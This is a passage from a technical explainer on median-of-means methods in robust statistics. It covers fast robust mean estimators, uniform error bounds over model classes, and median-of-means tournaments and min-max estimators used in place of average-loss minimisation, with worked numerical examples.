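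Their preprint's abstract gives the running time as O(n⁴ + n²d), and the published abstract gives O(n^3.5 + n²d). Both bounds are for the case where the number of blocks, K, is as large as n. The paper's analysis gives K^3.5 + K²d up to logarithmic factors, plus nd for computing the block means. This total is much smaller than either bound when K is small.

Later methods cut the cost further:

| Method | Time, up to logarithmic factors | Main tool |
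|---|---|---|
| Hopkins | nd + (d log(1/δ))^O(1) | Large semidefinite programs |
| Cherapanamjeri and colleagues | nd + K^3.5 + K²d | Smaller semidefinite programs |
| Lei and colleagues | nd + K²d | Eigenvectors |
| Depersin and Lecué | nd + uKd | A faster type of semidefinite program |
| Hopkins, Li and Zhang | nd + K²d² | Eigenvectors |

The algorithm in *Robust subgaussian estimation of a mean vector in nearly linear time* (Depersin and Lecué, 2019) also moves step by step, but it gives each block mean a weight and caps the weights so that it can ignore at most a tenth of the blocks. It has an extra failure probability of 10^(−u), where u is the number in the table. Reading the data already takes time nd, so the method is close to the fastest possible when K is at most √n, or when a fixed confidence such as 90% is enough.

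Their bound also holds with outliers, as long as there are at least 300 blocks per outlier. With K proportional to εn, contamination adds an error of order √(λmax ε), which does not grow with the dimension. The corresponding term in the geometric median's bound is √(Tr(Σ) ε). For 1% outliers and identity covariance in 1,000 dimensions, these terms are 0.1 and 3.2. This difference may be the better reason to use the more elaborate methods, since it matters at any confidence level.

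*A Fast Spectral Algorithm for Mean Estimation with Sub-Gaussian Rates* (Lei, Luh and colleagues, 2019) showed that semidefinite programming is unnecessary. The algorithm finds its direction by repeatedly computing the top eigenvector of a weighted matrix, which is a routine calculation.

The simplest of these methods to describe comes from Hopkins, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization*. After discarding the 1% of block means farthest from a rough first estimate, it runs a *filter*:

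1. Give all remaining block means equal weight.
2. Compute their weighted average and the direction in which their weighted variance is largest.
3. Reduce the weight of each block mean according to its squared distance from the average along that direction, and cap the weights so that no small group can dominate.
4. Repeat, and return the weighted average from the round with the smallest maximum variance.

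Computer scientists had developed the filter for adversarially corrupted data. The tournament searches for a point that is close to most block means in every direction, while the filter searches for a point around which the block means, after some reweighting, have small variance in every direction. These two notions of a centre are equivalent up to constants, so the filter also works on heavy-tailed data once the data have been averaged within blocks.

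The constants are still very large. The error bound of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues contains a factor of 480,000, and Depersin and Lecué's theorem needs more than 1.2 million blocks for a failure probability of 0.1%. Neither group tried to optimise these numbers, and *Polynomial-Time Near-Optimal Estimation over Certain Type-2 Convex Bodies* (2025) still builds on Depersin and Lecué's theorem with the same constants.

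### Other ways to measure the error

Instead of Euclidean distance, the shop may care about the largest error for any single product, which is the ℓ∞ norm of the error vector. This norm belongs to the ℓp family, in which the size of a vector is (|x₁|^p + … + |x_d|^p)^(1/p). Euclidean distance is the case p = 2, and larger p gives more weight to the largest coordinates.

Lugosi and Mendelson extended their approach to any norm. For each direction, they keep the points whose projection lies within r of the projections of most block means, and they return any point kept in every direction. The error bound has a confidence term like the one above and a second term that grows with the expected error of the plain average. The second term seems harmless, at least in Euclidean distance, where no estimator beats the average's expected error by more than a constant factor.

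Aden-Ali and colleagues show that this changes for p above 2. Suppose each data point has one nonzero entry in a random position, equal to +√d or −√d. The mean is 0 and the covariance matrix is the identity. With a million coordinates and 100 data points, the nonzero entries almost certainly fall in different positions, so the average has 100 entries of ±10. The coordinate-wise median-of-means with three or more blocks returns exactly 0, because at most one block mean is nonzero in any coordinate.

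They prove that the coordinate-wise median-of-means has the smallest possible worst-case expected error under every ℓp norm, up to a constant factor, when the covariance matrix is the identity. Let p̄ be the smaller of p and log d (or 1, if log d is below 1). The estimator uses 2⌈p̄/2⌉ − 1 blocks, which makes it the plain average for p up to 2. The behaviour changes at p̄ = 2⌈n/2⌉:

- If p̄ is at most 2⌈n/2⌉, the best possible expected error is of order d^(1/p̄)√(p̄/n), the same as for normal data.
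- If p̄ is larger, it is of order d^(1/(2⌈n/2⌉)), which is worse than for normal data.

For the ℓ∞ norm and a million coordinates, p̄ is 13.8, so the change comes between 12 and 13 data points. With 5 points, the error is of order 10, because a coordinate with standard deviation 1 can still take a value of size 10 with probability 1%. The median is off by about 10 when three of the five values are this large, which happens in about one coordinate in 100,000, or about ten of the million. No estimator can avoid errors of this order in the worst case.

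They also show that, for the ℓ∞ norm, the coordinate-wise estimate with 2⌈log(d/δ)⌉ blocks has a high-probability error of the best possible order, √(log(d/δ)/n), once n is at least of order log(d/δ). For the shop's 1,000 products at δ = 0.001, that means 28 blocks and a separate median for each product.

Estimators that compare projections in every direction, like the one for general norms, can do much worse here. When n is well below √d, there are distributions on which their ℓ∞ error is of order √d/n with probability at least 90%, for any number of blocks from three up. The best high-probability error for the other ℓp norms with p above 2 is still unknown.

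## When does the guarantee cover a whole class of models at once?

Estimating a mean vector involves estimating many means at once, one for each direction. Machine learning poses a more general version of this problem, in which each candidate model has its own expected loss. The learner estimates all of these losses from the same n examples, then chooses the model with the lowest estimate.

A guarantee for one mean doesn't cover a model chosen for its low estimated loss, because the choice depends on the data. Suppose each of 1,000 models has a 1% chance of a badly wrong estimate. On average, ten estimates will be badly wrong, and a learner who picks the model with the lowest estimate will tend to get one whose loss was badly underestimated. In the extreme case, a model memorises the training examples. Every block mean of its loss is then 0, and so is the median, however badly the model does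 on new examples.

The learner therefore needs a *uniform* bound, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates for all models are within r of their expected losses at the same time. The chosen model's expected loss is then at most 2r above the lowest in the class, because in the worst case the estimate for the chosen model is r too low and the estimate for the best one is r too high. Høgsgaard and Paudice (2025) point out in *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means* that a uniform bound also lets us assess any model on its own training data, which helps when there is too little data to set some aside for testing.

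### A finite list of candidates

For N candidates, we can add up the individual failure probabilities, as we did for the coordinates of a vector. This is called a *union bound*. It again leads to K = ⌈8 log(N/δ)⌉ blocks, which is 8 log N more than for a single mean, and the error is at most σ√(32 log(N/δ)/n), where σ is now the largest standard deviation of any model's loss. With n = 100,000 and δ = 1%, the guarantees are:

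| Candidates N | Blocks K | Median-of-means | Average, by Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 0.038σ | 0.032σ |
| 1,000 | 93 | 0.061σ | 1.0σ |
| 1,000,000 | 148 | 0.077σ | 32σ |
| 1.7 × 10¹³ | 281 | 0.11σ | 130,000σ |

The last row is Catoni's example of choosing 10 parameters out of 100, which gives about 17 trillion candidates. The median-of-means error for that many candidates is less than three times the error for one.

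The union bound over medians needs so few points because it lets different blocks be bad for different models. Lovas and Tukora use a simpler count in their uniform bound for time series. They call a block bad if it misses by more than r for at least one model. If fewer than half of the blocks are bad, every median is within r. The rest of the proof for a single mean carries over, including the parts about dependent data and corrupted blocks, but each block must now be large enough for all the models at once. If we bound the probability that a block is bad with Chebyshev's inequality and a union bound, 1,000 models need blocks of 4,000σ²/r² points. For independent data and δ = 1%, the total is 148,000σ²/r² points, compared with about 370σ²/r² for the union bound over medians.

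### Why infinite classes are different

Most classes of models are infinite, which makes log N infinite too. Even the class of straight lines through the origin is infinite, because the slope can be any real number. A better proof can't solve this for every class, because for some classes the estimates can't all be accurate at once. Suppose the data come from a continuous distribution, and consider all functions that equal 1 on some finite set of numbers and 0 everywhere else. Each function has mean 0, and median-of-means estimates that mean as exactly 0 with probability 1. But for any sample, the class contains a function that equals 1 at every data point, so the estimate of its mean is 1 instead of 0.

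So a uniform theorem has to measure how rich the class is. The proof in *Near-optimal mean estimators with respect to general norms* does this in three steps, which the tournament for vectors also relies on. Here F is the class of functions, such as the losses of all the candidate models, and the distance between two functions f and h is the square root of the expected value of (f(X) − h(X))².

The margin η₀ must be large enough that, for each function, a block mean differs from the true mean by more than η₀ with probability at most 5%. By Chebyshev's inequality, η₀ = σ√(20/m) is enough. For any one function, at least 90% of the blocks are then very likely to be accurate to within η₀. With 1,000 blocks, the Chernoff bound puts the chance that more than 100 are inaccurate at about one in a billion.

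A *net* is a finite set of functions such that every f in F lies within a distance η₁ of some member, written πf. A union bound extends the guarantee to every function in the net at once, and the net's size can grow exponentially with K. In the example with 1,000 blocks and a net of a million functions, the probability that any function in the net has fewer than 90% accurate blocks is about 0.1%.

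**From the net to its neighbours.** Two functions at a small distance can still differ greatly at rare points, and a block that contains such a point may be accurate for πf but not for f. In an extreme case, the class of finite-set functions, every member is at distance 0 from the zero function, so a net with one member is enough and this third step causes all the difficulty.

Let S be the largest number of blocks, over all f in F, on which moving from πf to f changes the error of the block mean by η₂ or more. Changing the data in one block changes S by at most 1, so the bounded differences inequality shows that S exceeds its expected value by 0.1K or more with probability at most exp(−0.02K). If the expected value is at most 0.1K, then, except with that probability, the change reaches η₂ on at most 20% of the blocks for every f. At least 90% − 20% = 70% of the block means therefore remain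 accurate to within η₀ + η₂. This is more than half, so their median is also accurate to within η₀ + η₂.

### Rademacher complexity

It remains to bound the expected value of S. The number of block means of size η₂ or more is at most the sum of all their sizes divided by η₂, so it is enough to control the largest such sum over the class. The proof does this by multiplying each data point's contribution by an independent random sign sᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with probability 1/2 each. The result is

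expected S ≤ (4K/η₂)(R + η₁/√m),

where R is the expected value of the largest |(1/n) Σ sᵢ w(Xᵢ)| over all differences w between two functions in F at most η₁ apart, after subtracting the mean of each difference. This kind of quantity is called a *Rademacher complexity*. The signs are pure noise, so it measures how well some function in the class can line up with noise by chance.

For the finite-set functions, one member equals 1 exactly where the sign is +1, so the complexity is at least about 1/2 for any n and the theorem gives no useful guarantee. The complexity shrinks as n grows for the linear functions ⟨v, x⟩ with ‖v‖ ≤ 1, if the data are vectors with mean zero and 1,000 uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1. The maximizing v points in the direction of (1/n) Σ sᵢXᵢ, so the complexity is the expected length of that vector, which is at most √(1,000/n). This bound is 0.1 for 100,000 data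 points.

The full theorem of Lugosi and Mendelson has these conditions, where c₀ to c₄ are positive constants that don't depend on the problem:

1. For every f in F, a block mean misses by more than η₀ with probability at most p, where p ≤ 0.05.
2. The logarithm of the size of the net is at most c₂K log(e/p).
3. R is at most c₃η₂, and η₂ is at least c₀η₁/√m.

Then, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−c₄K), every f in F satisfies

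|block mean of f − expected value of f| ≤ η₀ + η₂ on at least 0.6K blocks.

The median-of-means is therefore within η₀ + η₂ of the true mean for every function in the class at once. When K is of order log(1/δ), η₀ is the usual error σ√(log(1/δ)/n) for the worst single function, and η₂ is the additional error from covering the whole class.

Part of that extra error is unavoidable. When the task is to estimate the mean of a normal vector under a general norm, the class consists of the linear functions that define the norm. *Near-optimal mean estimators with respect to general norms* also proves that if this class contains more than about exp(cK) functions that are at least η apart, no estimator can guarantee an error below order η/√m, even at 50% confidence.

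The theorem shows how the error scales, but its constants are too large to be useful for choosing a sample size. By the bound on S, η₂ = 40(R + η₁/√m) is sufficient. For the linear functions above, with a net that contains only the zero function, 40R alone can be as large as 4 at 100,000 data points, which is four times the largest standard deviation in the class. It takes 160 million points to bring that term down to 0.1.

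### Replacing it with a Gaussian quantity

Rademacher complexities are often hard to calculate. For linear functions with weights in a general convex set, the complexity is the expected size of a random sum of data vectors, measured in a norm that depends on the set. Bartl and Mendelson (2025), in *Do we really need the Rademacher complexities?*, note that nobody knows how to compute this from the shape of the set except in special cases. We have a complete answer if we replace the random sum with a normal vector that has the same covariance matrix. The normal version is also often much smaller when the data are heavy-tailed.

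*Uniform mean estimation via generic chaining* gives an estimator whose error depends only on the normal version. Instead of one net, it uses a sequence of finer and finer ones, the s-th of which has at most 2^(2^s) functions. Each function is the end of a chain of steps through these nets. Later steps are more numerous but shorter, so a single-mean estimator such as the median-of-means can handle them with a lower failure probability and still make a small error. For estimating the expected squares of all functions in a class, the total error is of order

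D(G/√n + D√(log(1/δ)/n)),

where D is the square root of the largest expected square and G is the expected maximum of a family of normal variables with the same covariances as the functions.

This requires fourth moments bounded in terms of the second, and the distances between functions must be roughly known in advance. The procedure is also hard to compute because it needs a nearly optimal sequence of nets. Bartl and Mendelson use related ideas for learning with squared loss in a convex class. They show that two problems with the same covariance structure have the same upper bound on the amount of data needed, even if one is normal and the other heavy-tailed. Their result also relies on approximate distances, so it shows only what is possible in principle.

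### An explicit sample size

Høgsgaard and Paudice avoid Rademacher complexity for a different reason. It depends on n, so a bound that contains it may not tell us how large n must be. They ask directly for the *sample complexity*, the number of data points that makes every estimate accurate to within r with probability at least 1 − δ. They also allow infinite variance, with α as before and M now the largest expected value of |f(X) − E f(X)|^(1+α) over the class. The sufficient sample size is then of order

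(M/r^(1+α))^(1/α) × (log N + log(1/δ)),

where N is the size of a suitable finite approximation to the class. The first factor is the block size that a single mean would need, and the second is the number of blocks. For finite variance the first factor is σ²/r², and for α = 1/2 it is M²/r³. Some classes also need a minimum number of blocks, which this formula leaves out.

The approximation may depend on the sample and may fail on up to 0.32% of the blocks. This leeway matters for unbounded functions, because a single huge input can make the outputs of two nearly identical models differ greatly.

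The proof compares the real sample with imaginary ones:

1. Suppose the median-of-means fails for some function f. At least half of its block means are then wrong. In a second, independent "ghost" sample, almost all block means of the same f are right, because f was not chosen to fit that sample.
2. The true mean of f still appears in this comparison. A second ghost sample supplies block means that stand in for it. This is the new step, as the usual argument has only one ghost sample.
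3. Now everything depends on the values of f at finitely many points, so the finite approximation can replace the class.
4. The real and the first ghost sample have the same distribution, so we may toss a coin for each pair of blocks to decide which one belongs to which sample. For any one function, the chance that at least 47.7% of the blocks are wrong in one sample and fewer than 3.3% in the other is at most exp(−K/50). A union bound over the N functions finishes the proof.

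Their first application is *k-means clustering*, which looks for k centres that minimise the expected squared distance from a data point to the nearest centre. The data and the centres can lie anywhere in d-dimensional space. After rescaling the loss, they get a sample size of order

(M/r^(1+α))^(1/α) × (dk log k log(1/r) + log(1/δ)).

Bachem and colleagues' earlier bound for the plain average has (dk log k + log(1/δ))/δ in place of the second factor and requires a finite fourth moment. With 5 centres in 10 dimensions, r = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the old factor is about 87,000 and the new one about 190. The new guarantee holds for all sets of centres, so it applies whichever algorithm finds them.

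The second application is linear regression with d weights, a bound W on the length of the weight vector, and a loss that changes by at most L times the change in the prediction error. The second factor becomes d log(WL/r) + log(1/δ). Up to logarithmic factors, this matches what is known for the plain average on light-tailed data. The theorem as printed assumes that the inputs and outputs are independent, in which case the inputs could not help predict the outputs. This may be a notation error, since the bound uses only the typical sizes of the inputs and outputs.

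The constants are too large for any practical use. For finite variance, the main theorem requires at least 7,002 blocks of 102,400σ²/r² points each. The k-means theorem requires more than a billion blocks at δ = 0.001. Høgsgaard and Paudice did not try to optimise the constants and note that such arguments often produce large ones.

### Trimmed means do better with outliers

The theorem of Høgsgaard and Paudice assumes clean data. The function-by-function trimming in *Trimmed sample means for robust uniform mean estimation and regression* also works under adversarial contamination. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the errors are at most

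C(8E + ν_q(log(3/δ)/n)^(1−1/q) + ν_p ε^(1−1/p)),

where E is the expected value of the plain average's largest error over the class on clean data, and ν_p is the largest value of (E|f(X) − E f(X)|^p)^(1/p). The bound holds for every q between 1 and 2 and every p ≥ 1. E plays the same part as the Rademacher complexity and is closely related to it.

As with a single mean, trimming benefits more from lighter tails than median-of-means does. If fourth moments are finite, contamination adds an error of order ε^(3/4) to the trimmed estimate, or about 0.03 at ε = 1%. The comparable median-of-means bounds stay at order √ε, or 0.1, however many moments are finite. No estimator can improve the last two terms by more than a constant factor. Whether E is necessary is known only for the means of normal vectors. The constant C is again large, at 768 for contamination of up to 25%.

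### Large neural networks

None of these papers proves a bound for neural networks. Høgsgaard and Paudice mention large attention and language models as a reason to study heavy tails, but their worked examples are k-means and linear regression.

The union bound applies in principle, because a computer stores each weight with finite precision. With 16 bits per weight, a network with P weights has at most 2^(16P) possible settings, so log N is about 11P. For an error of 0.1σ, the finite-list formula then requires about 35,000 examples per weight, or 35 trillion for a network with a billion weights. The estimates could still be accurate with less data, because the calculation covers every setting of the weights, including those that training would never reach, and ignores that many settings give nearly the same predictions.

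A sharper guarantee would need a bound on the Rademacher complexity of the network's loss, or a small finite approximation to the class of losses. Høgsgaard and Paudice leave finding other classes with such an approximation as an open problem.

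## How does it replace the average loss in machine learning?

Empirical-risk minimisation (ERM) picks the model with the lowest average loss, so a single bad data point can change which model it picks. Suppose we fit a line through the origin, y = tx, to ten points scattered around y = 2x. The loss of slope t at a point (x, y) is (y − tx)², and the slope with the lowest average loss is Σxy/Σx², which is 2.03 for these data. If a misplaced decimal point turns one response from 10 into 100, the fitted slope jumps to 6.12.

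Here are the data after the error, split into five blocks:

| Block | Points (x, y) | Best slope for this block alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 3), (4, 7) | 1.82 |
| 2 | (2, 4), (3, 7) | 2.23 |
| 3 | (1, 1), (5, 100) | 19.27 |
| 4 | (2, 5), (4, 8) | 2.10 |
| 5 | (3, 5), (5, 11) | 2.06 |

ERM prefers 6.12 because the average loss there is 624, compared with 811 at a slope of 2.

An older remedy is to replace the squared loss with one that grows more slowly for large errors, such as the Huber loss. That would work here, because only a response is wrong. But Lecué and Lerasle (2017), in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, point out that such methods fail completely if even one input has a gross error. These methods solve an equation of the form Σ xᵢψ(yᵢ − txᵢ) = 0, in which the bounded function ψ limits the effect of a wrong y but nothing limits the factor xᵢ. Median-of-means methods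 can ignore the whole block that contains the bad point, whether the error is in the input or the response.

### Minimising the median-of-means of the loss

The simplest replacement for ERM keeps the minimisation and changes only the estimate of the expected loss. Write ℓ_f for the loss of model f, and MoM(ℓ_f) for the median of its K block averages. The chosen model is then

f̂ = argmin_f MoM(ℓ_f).

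At a slope of 2, the five block averages in the example are 1, 0.5, 4,050.5, 0.5 and 1, so their median is 1. At a slope of 6.12, the median is 162. The median is lowest at a slope of 1.914, where it is 0.81.

Lecué, Lerasle and Mathieu (2018), in *Robust classification via MOM minimization*, studied this estimator for classification with two labels, −1 and 1. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, ERM is quite robust, because a small fraction of outliers can change the average loss only slightly. But finding the model with the fewest errors is computationally hard even for linear classifiers. Practical methods therefore use a convex substitute such as the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yf(x))). This loss has no upper limit, so a single outlier can dominate the fit.

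Their theorem requires K to be more than four times the number of outliers. With Δ = 1/4 − (number of outliers)/K, the expected loss of the chosen model exceeds the best in the class by at most order

L × max(R, θ√(K/n))

with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−2Δ²K). Here L limits how fast the loss changes with the model's output (it is 1 for the logistic loss), R is the Rademacher complexity of the class, and θ bounds the root mean square of the outputs. For a linear classifier with p weights and K up to p, the bound is of order √(p/n). The inputs need only a finite second moment.

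### Why it helps to compare losses

For squared loss, a much better rate is possible. The difference between the losses of two models is

ℓ_f − ℓ_g = (f(x) − g(x))² + 2(y − g(x))(g(x) − f(x)).

Suppose g is the best model, its errors have standard deviation σ, and f differs from it by r on average (in root mean square). The difference between their squared losses is (f − g)² − 2(f − g)(Y − g). The first term has mean r², and the noise in the second has a standard deviation of about 2σr, so it shrinks as f approaches g. With blocks of m = n/K points, we can therefore tell the two models apart once r is of order σ√(K/n), or once the excess loss r² is of order σ²K/n. If we estimate the two losses separately, the noise doesn't shrink, and the smallest excess loss we can detect is of order σ²√(K/n). For 10,000 data points and 100 blocks, that is 0.1σ² instead of 0.01σ².

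With averages, this makes no difference to the result, because the difference between two averages is the average of the differences. Medians don't have this property. The slopes 1.914 and 2.10 show how far the two calculations can diverge:

| Block | Loss at 1.914 | Loss at 2.10 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 4,089 | 4,006 | 83 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
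| 5 | 1.30 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Median | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.35 |

The median loss is lower at 1.914, but four of the five blocks favour 2.10.

Lecué and Lerasle state that direct minimisation cannot achieve the faster rate. However, it seemed to do so in simulations by Lecué and colleagues, although their proof technique gives only the slower rate.

### Tournaments between models

Lugosi and Mendelson built a learning method on such comparisons in *Risk minimization by median-of-means tournaments* (2016). They considered the direct approach tempting, but found the estimated losses hard to control because the median is nonlinear. In a match between models f and h, h defeats f if

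(1/m) Σ [(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² − (h(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²] > 0

on more than half of the blocks, where the sum runs over the m points in a block.

When two models are nearly identical, the result of a match is mostly noise. The version in the survey by Lugosi and Mendelson therefore has three rounds, each with its own third of the data:

1. *Measure distances.* Estimate how far apart each pair of models is. Pairs closer than a chosen distance, of order r, draw automatically.
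2. *Play the matches.* A model qualifies if it wins or draws all of its matches. The best model f\* very probably qualifies, and every other qualifier must have drawn with it, so all of them are close to it.
3. *Compare the qualifiers.* A qualifier f wins its "home match" against h if the block average of (h(x) − f(x))(f(x) − y) is at least −cr² on more than half of the blocks, for a suitable constant c. Any qualifier that wins all of its home matches is a winner.

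The last round is necessary because a model h can be close to f\* and still have a noticeably higher loss. The excess loss of h is its squared distance from f\* plus twice the expected value of (h(x) − f\*(x))(f\*(x) − y). The second term can be large when the errors of f\* depend on the inputs, as they do when the true relationship is curved and all the models are straight lines. The home matches eliminate models for which this term is large.

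For linear regression with d coefficients and noise of variance σ², the tournament's coefficients are within order σ√(d/n) of the true ones with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−cd), where c is a constant. This requires inputs with slightly more than two finite moments and uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance. In the same setting, the standard guarantee for ERM at confidence 1 − δ has an extra factor of 1/δ, which is 1,000 at 99.9% confidence. A later version of the tournament adds a penalty for complicated models and, according to *Regularization, sparse recovery, and median-of-means tournaments* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2017), outperforms standard penalised methods in heavy-tailed problems.

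Nobody can run such a tournament on an infinite class because it would have to compare every pair of models. For this reason, Lugosi and Mendelson (2017) call tournaments "far from being computationally feasible" in *A remark on "Robust machine learning by median-of-means"*.

### The min-max estimator

Lecué and Lerasle kept the comparisons but replaced the tournament with a single optimisation problem. The *min-max MoM estimator* is

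f̂ = argmin_f max_g MoM(ℓ_f − ℓ_g).

For each model f, we find the model g that improves on it the most, as measured by the median over blocks of the difference in average loss. The estimator is the model f for which this largest improvement is smallest. The largest improvement is never negative, because g can be f itself, and if it is 0, no model improves on f by this measure. With one block, the estimator is ordinary empirical risk minimization (ERM).

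We can solve the example by hand. Of any two slopes, the one closer to a block's own best slope gives that block the lower loss. The median of the five best slopes is 2.10, so for any other slope, at least three of the five blocks have a lower loss at 2.10. This makes 2.10 the min-max estimate. By the same argument, if the model is a single constant, the min-max estimator is the median-of-means of the data, just as ERM gives the average. This shortcut doesn't work with several coefficients, because the blocks' best fits are then vectors, which have no natural order.

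*Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2020), the published version of the paper, says that nobody could implement the earlier MoM learning procedures and that the new estimator has the same sub-Gaussian error bounds as those procedures.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

The main theorem covers squared loss and a convex class of models, meaning that any weighted average of two models in the class is also in the class. In the version without a penalty, the genuine data points must be independent and have the same relevant second moments as the distribution of interest, though they need not be identically distributed. There are two further conditions, in which f\* is again the best model:

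- *Noise.* The product (y − f\*(x))(f(x) − f\*(x)) has variance at most σ² times the mean square of f(x) − f\*(x). This holds if the noise is independent of the inputs and has variance σ².
- *Spread.* The root mean square of f(x) − f\*(x) is at most θ₀ times its mean absolute value, so two models cannot differ only on very rare inputs. For linear models with normal inputs, θ₀ is about 1.25.

Lecué and colleagues note that the second condition can be restrictive, for example in recommendation systems. If each input represents one of d items chosen at random and the model has one coefficient per item, two models can differ on a single item. θ₀ is then √d, and the guarantee weakens quickly as d grows.

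Under these conditions, K must be at least eight times the number of outliers and at least a minimum set by the complexity of the class, which is of order d for linear regression with d coefficients. The excess loss of the min-max estimator is then at most order

σ²K/n

with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−7K/9216). With the smallest allowed K, it is of order σ²d/n as long as the number of outliers is at most of order d. This is the best possible rate even for clean normal data. With more outliers, the excess loss grows to order σ²ε for a contaminated fraction ε. That is the square of the unavoidable σ√ε for a single mean, so regression has the same kind of error floor.

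The constants make the theorem useless for planning an experiment. With normal inputs, the bound on the excess loss is about a million times σ²K/n, and 99% confidence requires nearly 7,000 blocks. Guaranteeing an excess loss below σ² then takes about 7 billion data points. The theorem also requires that fewer than one point in 1,200 be an outlier.

The proportionality to K is probably too pessimistic as well. For a single mean, we saw that increasing K hardly changes the random error as long as the blocks stay large. *Robust Variational Bayes by Min-Max Median Aggregation* (2025) makes a similar argument for the min-max approach, because the median of a loss difference becomes more accurate as the total sample grows, not just as each block grows.

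### Sparse linear regression

The theory also covers models with more coefficients than data points, as long as only a few of the coefficients matter. A common method for this case is the *LASSO*, which minimises the average squared loss plus λ‖t‖₁, where ‖t‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The penalty pushes most coefficients to exactly zero. Lecué and Lerasle's robust version, MOM-LASSO, is

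t̂ = argmin_t max_t′ [MoM(ℓ_t − ℓ_t′) + λ(‖t‖₁ − ‖t′‖₁)].

If only s of the d true coefficients are nonzero, the error of t̂ in Euclidean distance is at most of order

σ√(s log(ed/s)/n),

where σ now stands for a slightly higher moment of the noise. This holds with probability at least 1 − c₁exp(−c₂ s log(ed/s)) and with up to order s log(ed/s) outliers. For 10 nonzero coefficients out of 500, s log(ed/s) is about 49, while a full regression would have d = 500 in its place. The user doesn't need to know s, because a version of Lepski's method chooses K and λ.

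The ordinary LASSO has a similar error bound on clean data. But if the noise has only q moments, the bound on its failure probability falls roughly like n^(1−q/2) instead of exponentially. MOM-LASSO requires only slightly more than finite variance of the noise, but it still needs inputs with fairly light tails. Each coordinate must have about log d moments that grow no faster than those of a normal distribution.

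### The algorithm

To find f̂ exactly, we would have to search over all pairs of models. In practice, Lecué and his coauthors use gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For direct minimisation, one step looks like this:

1. Shuffle the data and cut them into K blocks.
2. Compute the average loss of the current model on each block, and find the *median block*, whose average is the median.
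3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the median block only, and move the parameters a small step against it.
4. Go back to line 1 with a new shuffle.

Line 3 works because a small change in the parameters usually leaves the same block in the middle. The median then changes exactly as that block's average does, so the two have the same gradient.

The min-max version keeps two models, f and g. It finds the median block of the loss difference ℓ_f − ℓ_g and takes a gradient step to lower the loss of f on that block. It then reshuffles the data, finds the new median block and does the same for g. Each update is meant to give one model a lower loss than the other. The algorithm can stop when the median difference is close to zero, because neither model then has an advantage. Lecué and Lerasle adapted four other standard LASSO algorithms in the same way.

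Each step computes the loss on all n points but uses the gradients of only n/K of them. In one of the experiments below, which has 630 points and 120 blocks, each step computes 630 losses and uses the gradients of about five points. The resulting gradient is as noisy as in ordinary training on batches of five, but the step takes a similar amount of computation to a full pass through the data.

Small blocks save time when a method's running time grows faster than the amount of data, as in kernel logistic regression, which draws curved boundaries by comparing every pair of data points. Lecué and colleagues timed several classifiers on 20,000 training and 20,000 test points. Their fast version of kernel logistic regression, which compares only points in the same block, took 1.2 seconds. The version that compares all pairs took 13.6 seconds, and a support vector machine, another kernel method,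 took 9.0 seconds. Linear models showed no such gain. MoM logistic regression took 1.05 seconds, while an ordinary linear classifier with a Huber-type loss took 0.008 seconds.

### Local minima and reshuffling

The average of convex losses is convex, so any local minimum is also global, but the median of convex functions need not be convex and can have local minima that are not global. In the example with five fixed blocks, the median-of-means loss has its lowest value, 0.81, at a slope of 1.914. It rises to 1.00 at 2.00 and falls to a second local minimum of 0.94 at 2.06. Both minima are at reasonable slopes, but a third is at 11.94, where the loss is 871. If gradient descent starts at a slope of 15, it moves down to 11.94 and gets stuck, because just below that slope the block with the outlier becomes the median block and pushes the slope back up.

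Reshuffling prevents the fit from getting stuck this way. The outlier is paired with a different point at every step and is in the median block only some of the time, so the average step from 11.94 goes back towards 2. Reshuffling also uses more of the data. With fixed blocks, the min-max slope of 2.10 is the least-squares fit to just the two points in block 4.

Lecué and Lerasle compared fixed and random blocks on 200 data points with 300 features, using 10 blocks and 500 iterations. With fixed blocks, the error jumped whenever the algorithm moved from one median block to another. With random blocks, the error fell faster and more smoothly, and the median loss difference approached zero. The fast kernel method above can't get this benefit because it computes its comparisons once for a fixed set of blocks.

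But reshuffling also changes the problem the algorithm solves. The statistical guarantees apply to the exact minimiser with one fixed set of blocks. For the reshuffled version of direct minimisation, Lecué and colleagues prove convergence to the minimiser of a different function, the median-of-means loss averaged over all possible shuffles. They expect the two functions to be close but do not prove an error bound for the new minimiser.

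Their convergence theorem also assumes away much of the difficulty. It requires the averaged function to have a single minimum and the average gradient to always point away from it, so that each step leads towards the minimum on average. Their plots suggest that this is plausible, even though the averaged function is still not convex. The theorem also requires the median block to stay the same under small changes in the parameters. They prove this for some distributions of the block averages, but not for normal ones. Lecué and Lerasle leave the convergence of the min-max algorithm as an open problem.

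### An outlier score

The algorithm can also help find suspicious data. Each point starts with a score of zero and gains one whenever it is in the median block. A gross outlier usually pushes its block's average far from the median, so its score stays low. The algorithm must reshuffle the points into new blocks, because with fixed blocks an outlier would have the same score as the other points in its block.

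Lecué and Lerasle tested the score on 200 points, four of them outliers, with 500 features per point. They used 10 blocks and 5,000 iterations. Each iteration selected two median blocks of 20 points, so the average score was 1,000. All four outliers scored 0.

The score depends on the task, whereas methods that remove unusual points before training do not. Lecué and colleagues argue that such cleaning can bias the result by deleting genuine extreme values, and can miss a small group of mislabelled points in the middle of the data. Their score does not flag a distant point on the correct side of the boundary, because it does not harm the classifier. Still, a genuine extreme value can also get a low score. The method scales poorly, because every point needs many chances to be selected.

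### Experiments with linear and kernel models

For the main LASSO experiment, Lecué and Lerasle generated 200 data points with 500 features, of which 10 mattered, and normal noise with standard deviation 1. They then added up to 15% outliers, in which every feature was 1 and the response was 10,000, and averaged the results over 70 runs.

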